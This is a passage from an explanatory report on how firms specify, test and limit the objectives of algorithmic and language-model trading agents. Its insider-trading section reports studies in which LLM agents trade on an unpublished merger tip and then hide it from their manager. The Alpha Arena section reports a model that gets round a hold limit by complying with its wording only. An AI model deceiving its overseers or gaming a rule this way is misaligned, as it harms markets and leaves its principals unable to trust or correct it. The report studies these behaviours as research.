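The models herded less, mainly because they ignored useful information. In one slow-adjustment session, the first six traders had bought four times, sold once and done nothing once, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 chose to sell if its own signal was blue, because it valued the asset at 30 in that case and expected a profit of about 32. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 even with a blue signal, so selling would lose about 21 on average.

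Hansen and Lee's summary says that models herd when guided towards profit-maximising decisions. The guidance was much stronger than this suggests, because the prompt told the models outright when it was best to follow the herd. In separate tests, the models received only a role that included the goal of maximising profit. These are the results with slow price adjustment:

| Wording | Profitable herding, share of decisions |
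|---|---|
| No guidance | 0% |
| Professional trader who maximises the firm's profits | 0% |
| Rational agent who uses all information to maximise payoff | 0.1% |
| Told when herding is the best choice | 47% |

Asking the models for profit changed almost nothing, because they still didn't make the calculation they had been missing. Telling them the answer raised their average expected payoff from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Even then they missed many opportunities, and Nova Pro never herded. A real firm can't supply the answer, because it doesn't know when the crowd is right. It could use ordinary code to estimate how much information recent trades contain and give the model the result. The firm might earn more this way, but if many firms did it, their agents would follow each other more.

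Models can also follow a word's usual meaning instead of the definition in the prompt. When Hansen and Lee defined red as the good signal and green as the bad one, Claude 3.5 bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, while Claude 3.7 mostly traded correctly. All four models are now several generations old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

### Trading on inside information

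In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. Under pressure to perform, it traded on the tip and later hid this from its manager, although the prompt had not told it to lie.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven open-weight models, all released by early 2025. They varied the pressure and used four kinds of instruction, from ethical to ruthless. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a team of three in which one gathered information, one recommended a trade, and one made the decision and reported to the manager.

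| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, then still hid the reason when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Single agents that traded on the tip hid the reason to the end in 88% of cases, compared with 91% for teams. The main difference was therefore that teams used the tip more often.

Under what the researchers call existential pressure, teams of agents told to behave ethically still kept up the deception in 80% of runs. This fell to 3% after further training on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, with guidance from a smaller model that had already had such training.

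*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The trade had already happened in the text they received, so the experiment measured only whether they preferred to hide it. Both were more inclined to hide it when the manager didn't know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen.

Shkolnikov also added the objective "maximise quarterly returns". With positively worded questions, this made Gemma 12 points more inclined to hide the tip when hiding it protected the profit. It also made Gemma 3 points more inclined to hide the tip when hiding it would forfeit the profit, although a model pursuing returns should have become more honest. The phrase may have prompted the model to imitate a ruthless trader rather than work out which choice would maximise returns. But this comparison was exploratory, and the models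 fell below the standard on checks of whether they understood the payoffs, so the results may simply reflect misunderstanding.

Shkolnikov argues that the 2023 demonstration doesn't show a model forming a deceptive aim of its own, because the experiment supplied the role and the objective. That is a fair point about the model, but the result still matters to a trading firm, which also supplies a role and an objective. Reliance on one scenario is a bigger problem for predicting real behaviour. *DecepEval* (2026) notes that the original test used only one, and these later studies reused its story. Descriptions of the test may also have been in recent models' training data.

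### Six models trading real money

Nof1's trial, called Alpha Arena, gave each model $10,000 of real money. It began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. The results come from Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*:

| Model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
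| Claude | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together they lost about 28% of the money. The models' stated goal was to maximise profit, so the four that lost money failed at it. This suggests poor skill or bad luck rather than a badly stated goal, which would be more likely to produce a good score and a result that the firm didn't want.

Luck could explain most of the ranking. Suppose a trader with no skill holds five times the account's value in a cryptocurrency that typically moves 2.5% a day. Over 17 days, the trader's return would have a standard deviation of about 52%, so neither a 22% gain nor a 63% loss would be surprising. Claude's account was up 23% on 20 October and finished down 31%.

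Some mistakes did show poor skill. In a test, a smaller Qwen model miscalculated its profit target, noticed that the numbers didn't match, and held the position instead of taking the profit. In early runs, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, although fees counted against the profit they were supposed to maximise. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which 20 copies of one model, each instructed to maximise its own profit, traded an asset worth 14. Prices typically differed from this value by about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.1 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also made the worst price forecasts, so its larger deviations probably came from poor skill rather than from misunderstanding the goal.

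The instructions still affected how much money the models could lose. Nof1 told the models to take fewer, larger positions to reduce fees. It also let them borrow and tied the size of each position to the model's stated confidence, which appeared unrelated to how well the models traded. Under these instructions, an overconfident model would take larger positions.

One pre-launch test revealed a clearer fault in the wording. Nof1 had temporarily banned more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash's private reasoning included complaints about the ban. The model then issued a command to set a trading plan and went back to holding, which followed the rule as written but defeated its purpose.

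A firm can help separate the two causes by changing the model and the instruction one at a time. If a stronger model does better with the same instruction, weak skill was probably the problem. If the same model does better with a clearer instruction, the wording probably contributed, though detailed instructions can also make up for weak skill. Either comparison needs many runs because a single 17-day result is weak evidence.

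### Rewriting "maximise profit, keep risk low"

Suppose a firm gives an agent $1 million and this instruction. The agent can hold cash or buy a share fund that it expects to earn 5% a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20%. The broker will lend it up to another $1 million, and for simplicity the loan costs the same as cash earns. Here are five reasonable readings:

| Reading | Amount in the fund | Expected extra profit a year | Standard deviation |
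|---|---|---|---|
| Seek profit first, and use risk only to break ties | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Seek the most profit without borrowing | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Lose over $10,000 on at most 1 day in 100 | $341,000 | $17,000 | $68,000 |
| Seek the highest Sharpe ratio | Any amount | 5% of the amount | 20% of the amount |
| Buy only assets that people call low-risk | $0 | $0 | $0 |

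Under the first reading, the agent would lose more than $10,000 on about one day in three. The Sharpe ratio doesn't determine the position size, because doubling the position doubles both the profit and the risk.

If the firm wanted the third reading, it could write:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Maximise expected profit after fees over the next 20 trading days. Value holdings at what current buyers would pay. |
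| Quantity | Hold no more than $340,000 of the fund. |
| Permitted instruments | Trade only this fund. Keep the rest in cash. Do not borrow, sell short or use derivatives. |
| Prohibited information | Use only the supplied prices and published news. If you receive information that may not be public, stop trading and send it only to the compliance team. |
| Stopping rule | If the account falls to $970,000, cancel open orders, keep the current holding, send no new orders and alert the duty trader. |
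| Default when unsure | If data is missing or instructions conflict, do not trade. Ask the duty trader. |

The quantities leave little room for interpretation, but they depend on the firm's estimate of volatility. If volatility doubles, a $340,000 holding loses more than $10,000 on about one day in eight instead of one in 100. Ordinary price movements will also sometimes trigger the stopping rule even when nothing is wrong. This would happen in roughly one in ten 20-day periods if the agent holds the maximum throughout.

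As with the data failures discussed earlier, the default has risks whether it is to wait or to sell. Models will also differ in how readily they classify a situation as uncertain, so replacing the model can change the agent's behaviour even if the instruction stays the same.

Wording a goal carefully can't make the model obey it. The firm can use ordinary code to enforce the holding limit, the list of instruments and the stopping rule. A ban on using inside information is harder to enforce this way, because someone has to judge whether the information is public. A rumour on an open message board may have come from an employee who knew about a merger, and the agent and the duty trader may both be unable to tell.

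## Testing the objective before release and checking it in live trading

Most software tests compare a program's behaviour with its specification, so in a trading system they can show whether the code carries out the stated objective, but not whether that objective was a good one. The selling program in the flash crash would probably have passed such tests, because it followed its 9% target while the market collapsed. To test the objective itself, a firm has to compare the system's behaviour with what the firm intended, which someone needs to write down separately, in plain words, before seeing any results.

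The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Many kept an inventory that described each algorithm's intended behaviour, which the FCA counted as good practice. With such a description, a firm can use these tests, roughly in this order:

| Test | What it can show about the objective | What it misses |
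|---|---|---|
| Scoring known cases | Whether the formula ranks good and bad trading correctly | Strategies nobody thought of |
| Backtest | Whether the objective leads to sensible trades at recorded prices | Other traders' reactions |
| Simulated market | Whether moving prices or misleading others raises the score | Reactions the simulated traders lack |
| Stress scenarios | Whether the incentives change in a crisis | Crises nobody built |
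| Formal proof | Whether the rules allow a particular bad outcome | Whether they are the right rules |
| Staged release | How the system behaves among real traders | Effects that appear only at full size |
| Live checks | How the system earns its score | Harm that hasn't happened yet |

### Scoring known cases

The simplest test needs no training and hardly any data. The firm collects real or invented examples of trading, asks experienced traders and compliance staff to rank them, and compares that ranking with the objective's scores. In the earlier VWAP example, fast selling scored 16 cents a share better than even selling but earned the fund $5,000 less. Scoring those two schedules on paper would have exposed the fault before anyone wrote code.

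The examples should include a reckless bet that happened to make money and misconduct such as Coscia's 0.61-second cycle of fake orders. If either scores near the top, the formula needs another term or a separate limit. But people can only list strategies they can imagine, and a learning system will try many others.

### Backtests and the missing reactions

A backtest runs the program on recorded market data. It can reveal an objective that leads to constant trading or huge positions, but the traders in that data don't respond to the program's orders. If a backtest fills every order at the recorded price, selling 100,000 shares has no price impact at any speed, so selling them all at once gets the best score for any positive risk aversion.

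Developers who test a program on recorded prices usually add a formula for price impact. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) charged each trade a cost that grew with the square root of its size. Such a charge makes large trades more expensive but leaves the later recorded prices unchanged. The program therefore can't profit from pushing the price during the test, so a reward that encourages manipulation looks harmless. The accuracy of the estimated trading cost also depends on the formula the developers chose.

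Even without these problems, a good backtest may be luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio, SR, as

Standard error = √[(1 + SR² / 2q) / y]

where q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. With daily returns and an ordinary Sharpe ratio, this is close to 1/√y. A ratio of 1 therefore needs about four years of data to be two standard errors above zero. A ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years.

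If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 1, a four-year record gives the measured ratio only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors above zero. Raising that chance to 80% takes about eight years. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list neglecting this probability among five common errors.

Fast programs gather evidence sooner. A market maker with a yearly ratio of 10 passes the same threshold in about 12 trading days. But it trades so often that other traders' reactions matter a great deal, and more recorded data doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how they will react.

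### Correcting for the number of trials

Developers rarely test just one strategy. If they try N independent strategies with no skill at all, the best one will, on average, show a yearly Sharpe ratio of about

[0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 0.368/N)] / √y

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed result stays below with probability p. For 100 strategies and one year, this is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5.

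| Strategies tried | Best after 1 year | Best after 4 years | Best after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.93 | 1.22 |

Bailey and colleagues calculated that with five years of data, trying 45 strategies is enough to expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck alone. Setting some data aside for a final test helps, but only if developers don't keep testing new versions on it.

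The usual correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), introduced by Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²)]

SR is now the ratio per period, such as a day, T is the number of periods, and SR₀ is the highest ratio expected from luck alone. Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are, and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns occur. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Researchers commonly require a DSR of at least 0.95.

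Suppose a firm tries 100 versions of a reward on four years of daily data, and the best has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2. Luck alone should give the best of 100 versions a ratio of about 1.27. The result is four standard errors above zero but only 1.5 above what luck should produce. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is 0.93, so the strategy fails.

Many of those versions may be nearly identical, though, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) counts the effective number of independent trials. If the 100 versions amount to only 10 independent trials, the DSR rises to 0.99 and the strategy passes. The adjustment is reasonable, but it gives firms an incentive to undercount trials, so a firm should report the DSR both with and without it.

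A DSR of 0.93 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was 1.27 would do worse than this one 93% of the time. It doesn't mean that the strategy has a 93% chance of working. López de Prado and colleagues list a similar common error, which is to confuse p-values with the probability that an investment is effective.

Changes to the objective also count as trials, because each time developers adjust the risk aversion or a penalty and rerun the backtest, they get another chance to be lucky. Gencay built a system that records every trial automatically and had a language model, GPT-4.1, propose 100 strategies for US shares. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. After 102 recorded trials, luck alone could explain a ratio of 1.21, and the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) was 0.86. On data from 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, while holding the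 shares gave 0.60.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a strategy is worthless. In each of five smaller searches, Gencay found that the chosen strategy failed the test but made money in the later period. The test is especially hard to pass when the record is short. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 trials and only 139 test days, so a strategy had to beat a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized.

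Passing doesn't prove much about the objective either. Gencay deliberately gave one strategy the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of about 35. Its DSR was still 1.00, because the DSR corrects only for luck. The crash-insurance strategy described earlier could also pass if the data contained no crash. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that different backtesting programs can give materially different ratios for the same strategy. Running the strategy in a second program can catch that problem, but it checks the code rather than the objective.

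### Simulated markets that react

To find out whether an objective rewards moving prices, the firm needs to test it against traders who respond to the system's orders. ABIDES, a free simulator that Byrd and colleagues released in 2019, simulates an exchange and many separate trading programs, and processes the messages between them in time order, to the nanosecond. When a trader sends an order, the exchange receives it after a network delay, matches it against its order book and sends back the result. The other traders see the new book and may change their own orders. The simulated traders can include noise traders, trend followers, market makers and traders who estimate what the share is worth.

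The firm can simulate the same market with and without its program, using the same random numbers. The average price difference over many runs estimates the program's effect on the market. Tran and Yu's forced-deviation audit relies on the same kind of copying. Nobody can make this comparison directly in a real market, because each trading day happens only once.

The test should measure side effects as well as the score. In Byrd's spoofing experiment, one program was trained only on profit, and the traders who relied on the order book lost about 12 times as much as it earned. A report of the program's earnings alone would have made the objective look excellent.

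The results are more trustworthy when the simulation is more realistic. Researchers usually check whether it reproduces known patterns in real prices, such as frequent extreme returns and volatile periods that cluster together. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, note that even simple models with a few types of trader can reproduce these patterns. Matching them is therefore weak evidence that the simulated traders would respond to a new program as real ones would.

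Choi and Choi also criticise researchers for confusing calibration with validation. Calibration means adjusting a simulator until its output fits the data, while validation means checking whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, preferably against data that developers didn't use to adjust it. When testing an objective, the most important thing to validate is how prices respond to orders. Two simulators could both match historical volatility, yet the round trip in the earlier example would lose money in one with linear impact and make money in one with square-root impact. The firm can compare simulated price responses with those that followed its own past orders, though few of those orders will have been very large.

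The simulation mentioned earlier, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is building with two central banks, has a different purpose. In *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will act as portfolio managers. Researchers will study how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. According to a BIS poster, the project will also examine whether stress amplifies correlated behaviour and explore ways to change it.

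The project was still under way in June 2026. It could help show which instructions make agents herd, something a firm can't learn by testing its own agent alone. It is less likely to reveal spoofing or other order-book tactics, because it focuses on how agents divide money between assets.

### Stress scenarios designed to expose the objective

Simulations normally cover mostly ordinary conditions, so the firm also has to create difficult ones. The FCA found that some firms replayed past periods of stress, some invented scenarios and some did both. Replayed crises are realistic in many details, but the program being tested can't make them worse, while invented ones can include traders who react to its trades.

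The firm can also use a second program to search for conditions in which the trading program behaves badly. In 2020 Thomas Spooner and Rahul Savani trained market-making programs against an adversary that chose the market conditions, and the programs learned to be more cautious without an explicit penalty for holding inventory. To test an objective, though, an adversary should look for situations where the trading program scores well but does a lot of harm to others. A search for losses would miss these situations because the program's score is high.

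It helps to run each scenario twice, changing only the feature that might create a bad incentive:

| Scenario | Change in the second run | Sign of a wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| A fund will sell at $99, and the price is $99.30 | Remove the fund | The program sells only when the fund is there |
| Re-trading doubles the volume | Keep the same investors but remove the re-trading | The program sells twice as fast in the first run |
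| The firm holds a contract on the day's VWAP | Remove the contract | The program pays more than necessary only when the firm holds the contract |
| An agent receives an unpublished merger tip | Remove the tip | The agent buys only after receiving the tip |

The second scenario also shows the limits of a standard stress test. EU rules require firms to test their systems every year with twice the highest trading volume and number of messages of the previous six months. The program from 2010 could have passed by processing the extra volume correctly and selling twice as much. These tests check capacity, so a firm needs other tests to learn whether the program's response makes sense.

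An objective that produces no failures in 1,000 random test scenarios could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3% per scenario, at 95% confidence. If every trading day were like one of those scenarios, the chance of at least one failure in 250 days could be as high as 53%. The possibility of a crisis unlike any of the scenarios adds to that risk.

Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Breeden (2026) replied in an April letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Bank was studying scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and core financial markets, and separately pursuing the work on herding. Both concern the financial system as a whole, so firms would still have to test their own objectives.

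### What a formal proof can establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a given property for every possible input. Some of the clearest results in finance concern exchanges, because their rules are precise. In 2022 Mohit Garg and colleagues proved that three properties fully determine which trades an exchange should make. One was price-time priority, which means that orders with the best price trade first, and earlier orders go first when prices are equal. They also built a checker that finds violations of these properties in an exchange's records.

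A firm can prove similar properties of its own trading code. Suppose a program is allowed to hold at most 1,000 shares and already holds 700. It sends an order to buy 300 more, then sends another for 300 before the first one trades. If the code checks the limit against only the shares already held, it allows both orders, and the program may end up with 1,300 shares. An ordinary test could easily miss this, because it happens only when the second order is sent before the first one trades. A verification tool would find that sequence, and after developers changed the code to count open orders, the tool could prove that the problem was gone. The proof would still depend on the exchange reporting every trade correctly.

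Researchers can prove simple properties of small neural networks. For a large learning system, the conventional code that checks its orders is usually easier to verify than the system itself.

Proving that code follows a specification doesn't establish that the specification is right. A firm could have proved in 2010 that its program would never sell more than 9% of the previous minute's volume. The proof would have been correct, and the program would have sold just as fast as it did. Compliance with rules against spoofing is also hard to prove, because spoofing depends on intent and a proof needs an exact condition. A firm might prove that every order stays in the book for at least half a second, but its program could still mislead other traders with orders that stay for 0.6 seconds.

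Verification can reveal conflicts within a specification. The rewritten target for the 2010 order allows 750 contracts a minute from 2:32 to 4:12, so the program can sell all 75,000 only if it sells at full speed throughout. A verification tool could show that any pause caused by the price limit would leave some contracts unsold. Someone at the firm would then have to decide whether finishing the sale or respecting the price limit matters more, a question the developers might otherwise have overlooked.

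### Releasing the system in stages

A staged release starts with small orders and capped losses, and expands only if the results match predictions written in advance. According to the FCA, firms sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely. Before using an established algorithm in another market, many also reviewed it as if it were new.

Pilot trades quickly reveal some mistakes. In the earlier example, someone converted prices from dollars to cents without changing the risk aversion. A single pilot order of 1,000 shares is enough to notice this mistake, because the program would sell 976 shares in the first period instead of the correct 466.

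Costs are much harder to check. At a risk aversion of 0.00001, the model predicts these results for the fund's sale at different sizes:

| Order size | Expected cost | Standard deviation | Orders needed to detect the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | $0.31 | $125 | About 640,000 |
| 10,000 shares | $31 | $1,246 | About 6,400 |
| 100,000 shares | $3,107 | $12,462 | About 64 |

The last column gives the number of orders needed for the average cost to be two standard errors above zero. A small pilot is safe because it barely moves the price, but for the same reason the firm learns almost nothing from it about price impact. The firm therefore has to increase the size in steps and treat each step as a new test. It can also assign orders at random to the old and new programs, so that a rising market doesn't make one of them look better.

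Loss caps limit the damage but sometimes stop a good system. Suppose a firm predicts that its market maker will earn an average of $1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and ends the 20-day pilot if total losses reach $30,000. About one pilot in 25 would reach the cap even if the prediction were right. A short pilot also provides little evidence about rare losses. With the crash-insurance strategy, 98% of 20-day pilots would end without such a loss.

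Unexpectedly high profits deserve the same attention as losses. If the market maker earns $4,000 a day, about 2.7 standard errors above the predicted $1,000, it may be profiting in a way its developers never intended. People are less likely to look for a fault while the system is making money.

### Checking how the live system earns its score

After release, the firm can watch for behaviour that raises the score in ways it did not intend. A market maker, for example, is supposed to earn most of its profit from the spread. If it buys 100,000 shares and sells 100,000 in a day, trading on average one cent better than the mid-price, it earns $2,000 from the spread. If its total profit is $10,000, the other $8,000 came from price changes while it held inventory. The program is behaving more like a speculator, which its objective may allow but the firm may not want.

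If the price rises while the program buys and falls back after it sells, the program may have caused the rise, or it may have accurately forecast short-term changes that would have happened anyway. The experiment with withheld orders described earlier can distinguish between these explanations.

The program's share of market volume shows when it could have the most influence, but a daily average can hide those periods. A program that trades 20,000 of a day's million shares accounts for 2% of the day's volume. If it trades 8,000 of them in the final minute, when the whole market trades only 20,000, it accounts for 40% of the volume in a minute that helps set the closing price.

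Cancellation rates need similar care, because honest market makers cancel most of their orders. The timing of cancellations is more informative. If a program usually keeps its large bids for several seconds but removes nine in ten within a second of selling, those bids may have been placed to attract buyers.

Systems that keep learning can also drift from the version the firm approved. Suppose each weekly retraining makes the average order 2% larger, and the firm investigates any change above 5%. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it will never investigate, although the orders will be 2.8 times as large after a year. Comparing each version with the approved one would trigger an investigation in the third week.

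When a system's live behaviour looks different, the firm can run the approved version and the current one on a fixed set of recorded market situations to help find the cause. If their actions differ, the system has changed. If their actions match, the market has probably changed.

For a market maker, the firm might set triggers like these:

| Measure | Predicted | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|
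| Share of profit from price changes | 20% | Above 50% for five days |
| Share of volume in any minute | Up to 10% | Above 20% |
| Large orders cancelled within a second of a trade on the other side | 10% | Above 30% |
| Price reversal after the program stops buying | 1 cent | Above 3 cents |
| Actions that differ from the approved version | 0% | Above 5% |

The numbers are illustrative, and each firm would have to base them on its own tests. Adding measures also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent measures each raise a false alarm on 1% of days, staff would have at least one to investigate on about 18% of days.

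### When to change the objective and who approves it

A trigger should start an investigation, since the objective may not be at fault. The firm can first feed the recorded data into the approved code. If the code produces different orders from the live system, the fault probably lies in the software or an unapproved update. If the orders match, the firm should check how the objective scored them. A high score for bad behaviour points to the objective, while a low score suggests poor training or a changed market, in which case rewriting the objective may not help.

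The firm should then run the new objective through the tests again, starting with the known cases. It should add the behaviour that caused the problem to those cases, so that the tests catch it if a later version brings it back.

The European Commission's standard for algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a person chosen by senior management to authorise every new trading algorithm and every substantial update. The firm must record when each material software change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. It must also tell the responsible traders, compliance staff and risk managers about changes to what its systems do. Ideally, the person who approves a new objective wouldn't receive a bonus based on its profit, though the regulation doesn't explicitly require this.

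ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance as a substantial update, including retraining a machine-learning component. It also defines a trading strategy as decision logic that pursues "a defined trading objective". Changing a reward function would therefore almost certainly qualify as a substantial update, and so would editing a sentence in a language model's instructions if it could change the trades. The briefing also warns firms about the drift described above, in which small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

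### Testing duties in the EU and the UK

The regulation requires firms to have a method for developing and testing algorithms before release. The method must ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", follows the rules of the exchange, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Firms must test for unintended behaviour and market disruption in an environment separate from live trading. Before release, they must also set limits on the number of assets the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses.

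A separate requirement, conformance testing, checks only whether the algorithm communicates correctly with the exchange and processes the exchange's data properly. An algorithm whose objective rewards spoofing could pass, because the exchange would process its fake orders like any others.

The European Commission exempts algorithms that only make investment decisions from these testing requirements if people carry out the trades manually. But ESMA counts models that produce signals for automated trading as part of algorithmic trading. A language model that summarises news for a human trader might therefore be exempt, while one that feeds the same summary into a pricing program would not be.

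Every year, the firm must review and validate its algorithms, its approval process and its overall compliance. The risk management function writes a validation report, the internal audit function checks it if there is one, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any weaknesses found. If a system retrains every week, yearly validation alone would leave 51 versions a year unvalidated, so the rules on material changes matter more.

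The UK kept its own version of the standard after leaving the EU, and the FCA used it in the 2025 review. The FCA found that self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that all ten firms had adequate automatic checks on their orders. Testing was less consistent. Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's tests.

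The FCA required two firms to formally confirm improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review created no new requirements. More recently, Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that the FCA might act on failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial firms, though these were not specific to trading algorithms.

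The weakness most relevant to writing an objective was that some firms focused on whether an algorithm worked and considered misconduct more in their post-trade checks. By then, a learning system may already have been rewarded for misconduct many times. The FCA wants firms to consider these risks throughout development and testing, when the objective is still easy to change and nobody outside the firm has lost money.

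## Limits and stops that act before a person can

A person watching a live trading system can only prevent its next orders, so the cost of a fault depends on how long it takes to stop the system:

Loss before the stop = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

If a faulty program loses $2,000 a minute, and its supervisor needs three minutes to notice, five to decide and one to cancel its orders, the firm loses $18,000. An automatic limit can cut all three delays to almost nothing, but it reacts only to what somebody has expressed as a number beforehand, such as a price, a quantity or a loss.

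### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was meant to take each customer's order and send smaller orders to exchanges until the customer's order was filled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router came to keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

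The router's eight servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code to replace Power Peg but missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the missed server and started Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had the counter.

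In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Here is what a faster stop would have meant at the same average rates:

| Time until the stop | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
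|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 1,200 | $2 million | $140,000 |
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million | $850,000 |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real figures for the first minutes were probably lower, because the fault later spread to more servers. The first row shows the $2 million maximum that Knight had already set for the account where these positions collected. Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

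From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in the account. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

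The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new customer orders started it there too.

Knight's staff noticed something wrong almost immediately, so most of the 45 minutes went on deciding and acting. They had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A firm can prepare that guidance with a simple comparison. Stopping at once is worthwhile if

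chance of a serious fault × loss per minute × minutes saved > cost of stopping

Suppose disconnecting the router would cost $1 million in lost business and end a fault ten minutes sooner than diagnosing it first. If a serious fault loses $10 million a minute, disconnecting is the better choice when the chance of one is more than 1%. Knight's staff didn't know their loss rate, but an unexplained position growing by over $100 million a minute should have been enough reason to disconnect.

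### Limits on price, size and position

A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

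Knight's case also shows why a firm needs several kinds of limit. A price limit blocks orders too far from the current price. Knight's was 9.5%, but it didn't apply to customer orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 of these did. A size limit on single orders blocks unusually large ones, but Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares, so nearly all of them would have passed. The US rule therefore also covers orders that are erroneous when added up over a short period.

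A position limit would have worked much better if it had counted open orders as well as completed trades. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these ignored open orders. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, such a check blocks any order that would take the total above 1,000. This limit comes from the intended objective, and it works whatever the price, the size of each order or the cause of the fault.

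These checks should run outside the program they control, so that a fault in the program or a change in what it has learned can't remove them. In the FCA's 2025 review, many firms ran them on an internal server that every order had to pass through. But some firms hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for the limits, which can easily go out of date if nobody is assigned to maintain them.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing mistake

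On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. They typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives approximate amounts for each stage:

| Stage | Stopped | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry, hard blocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
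| Missing data and closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

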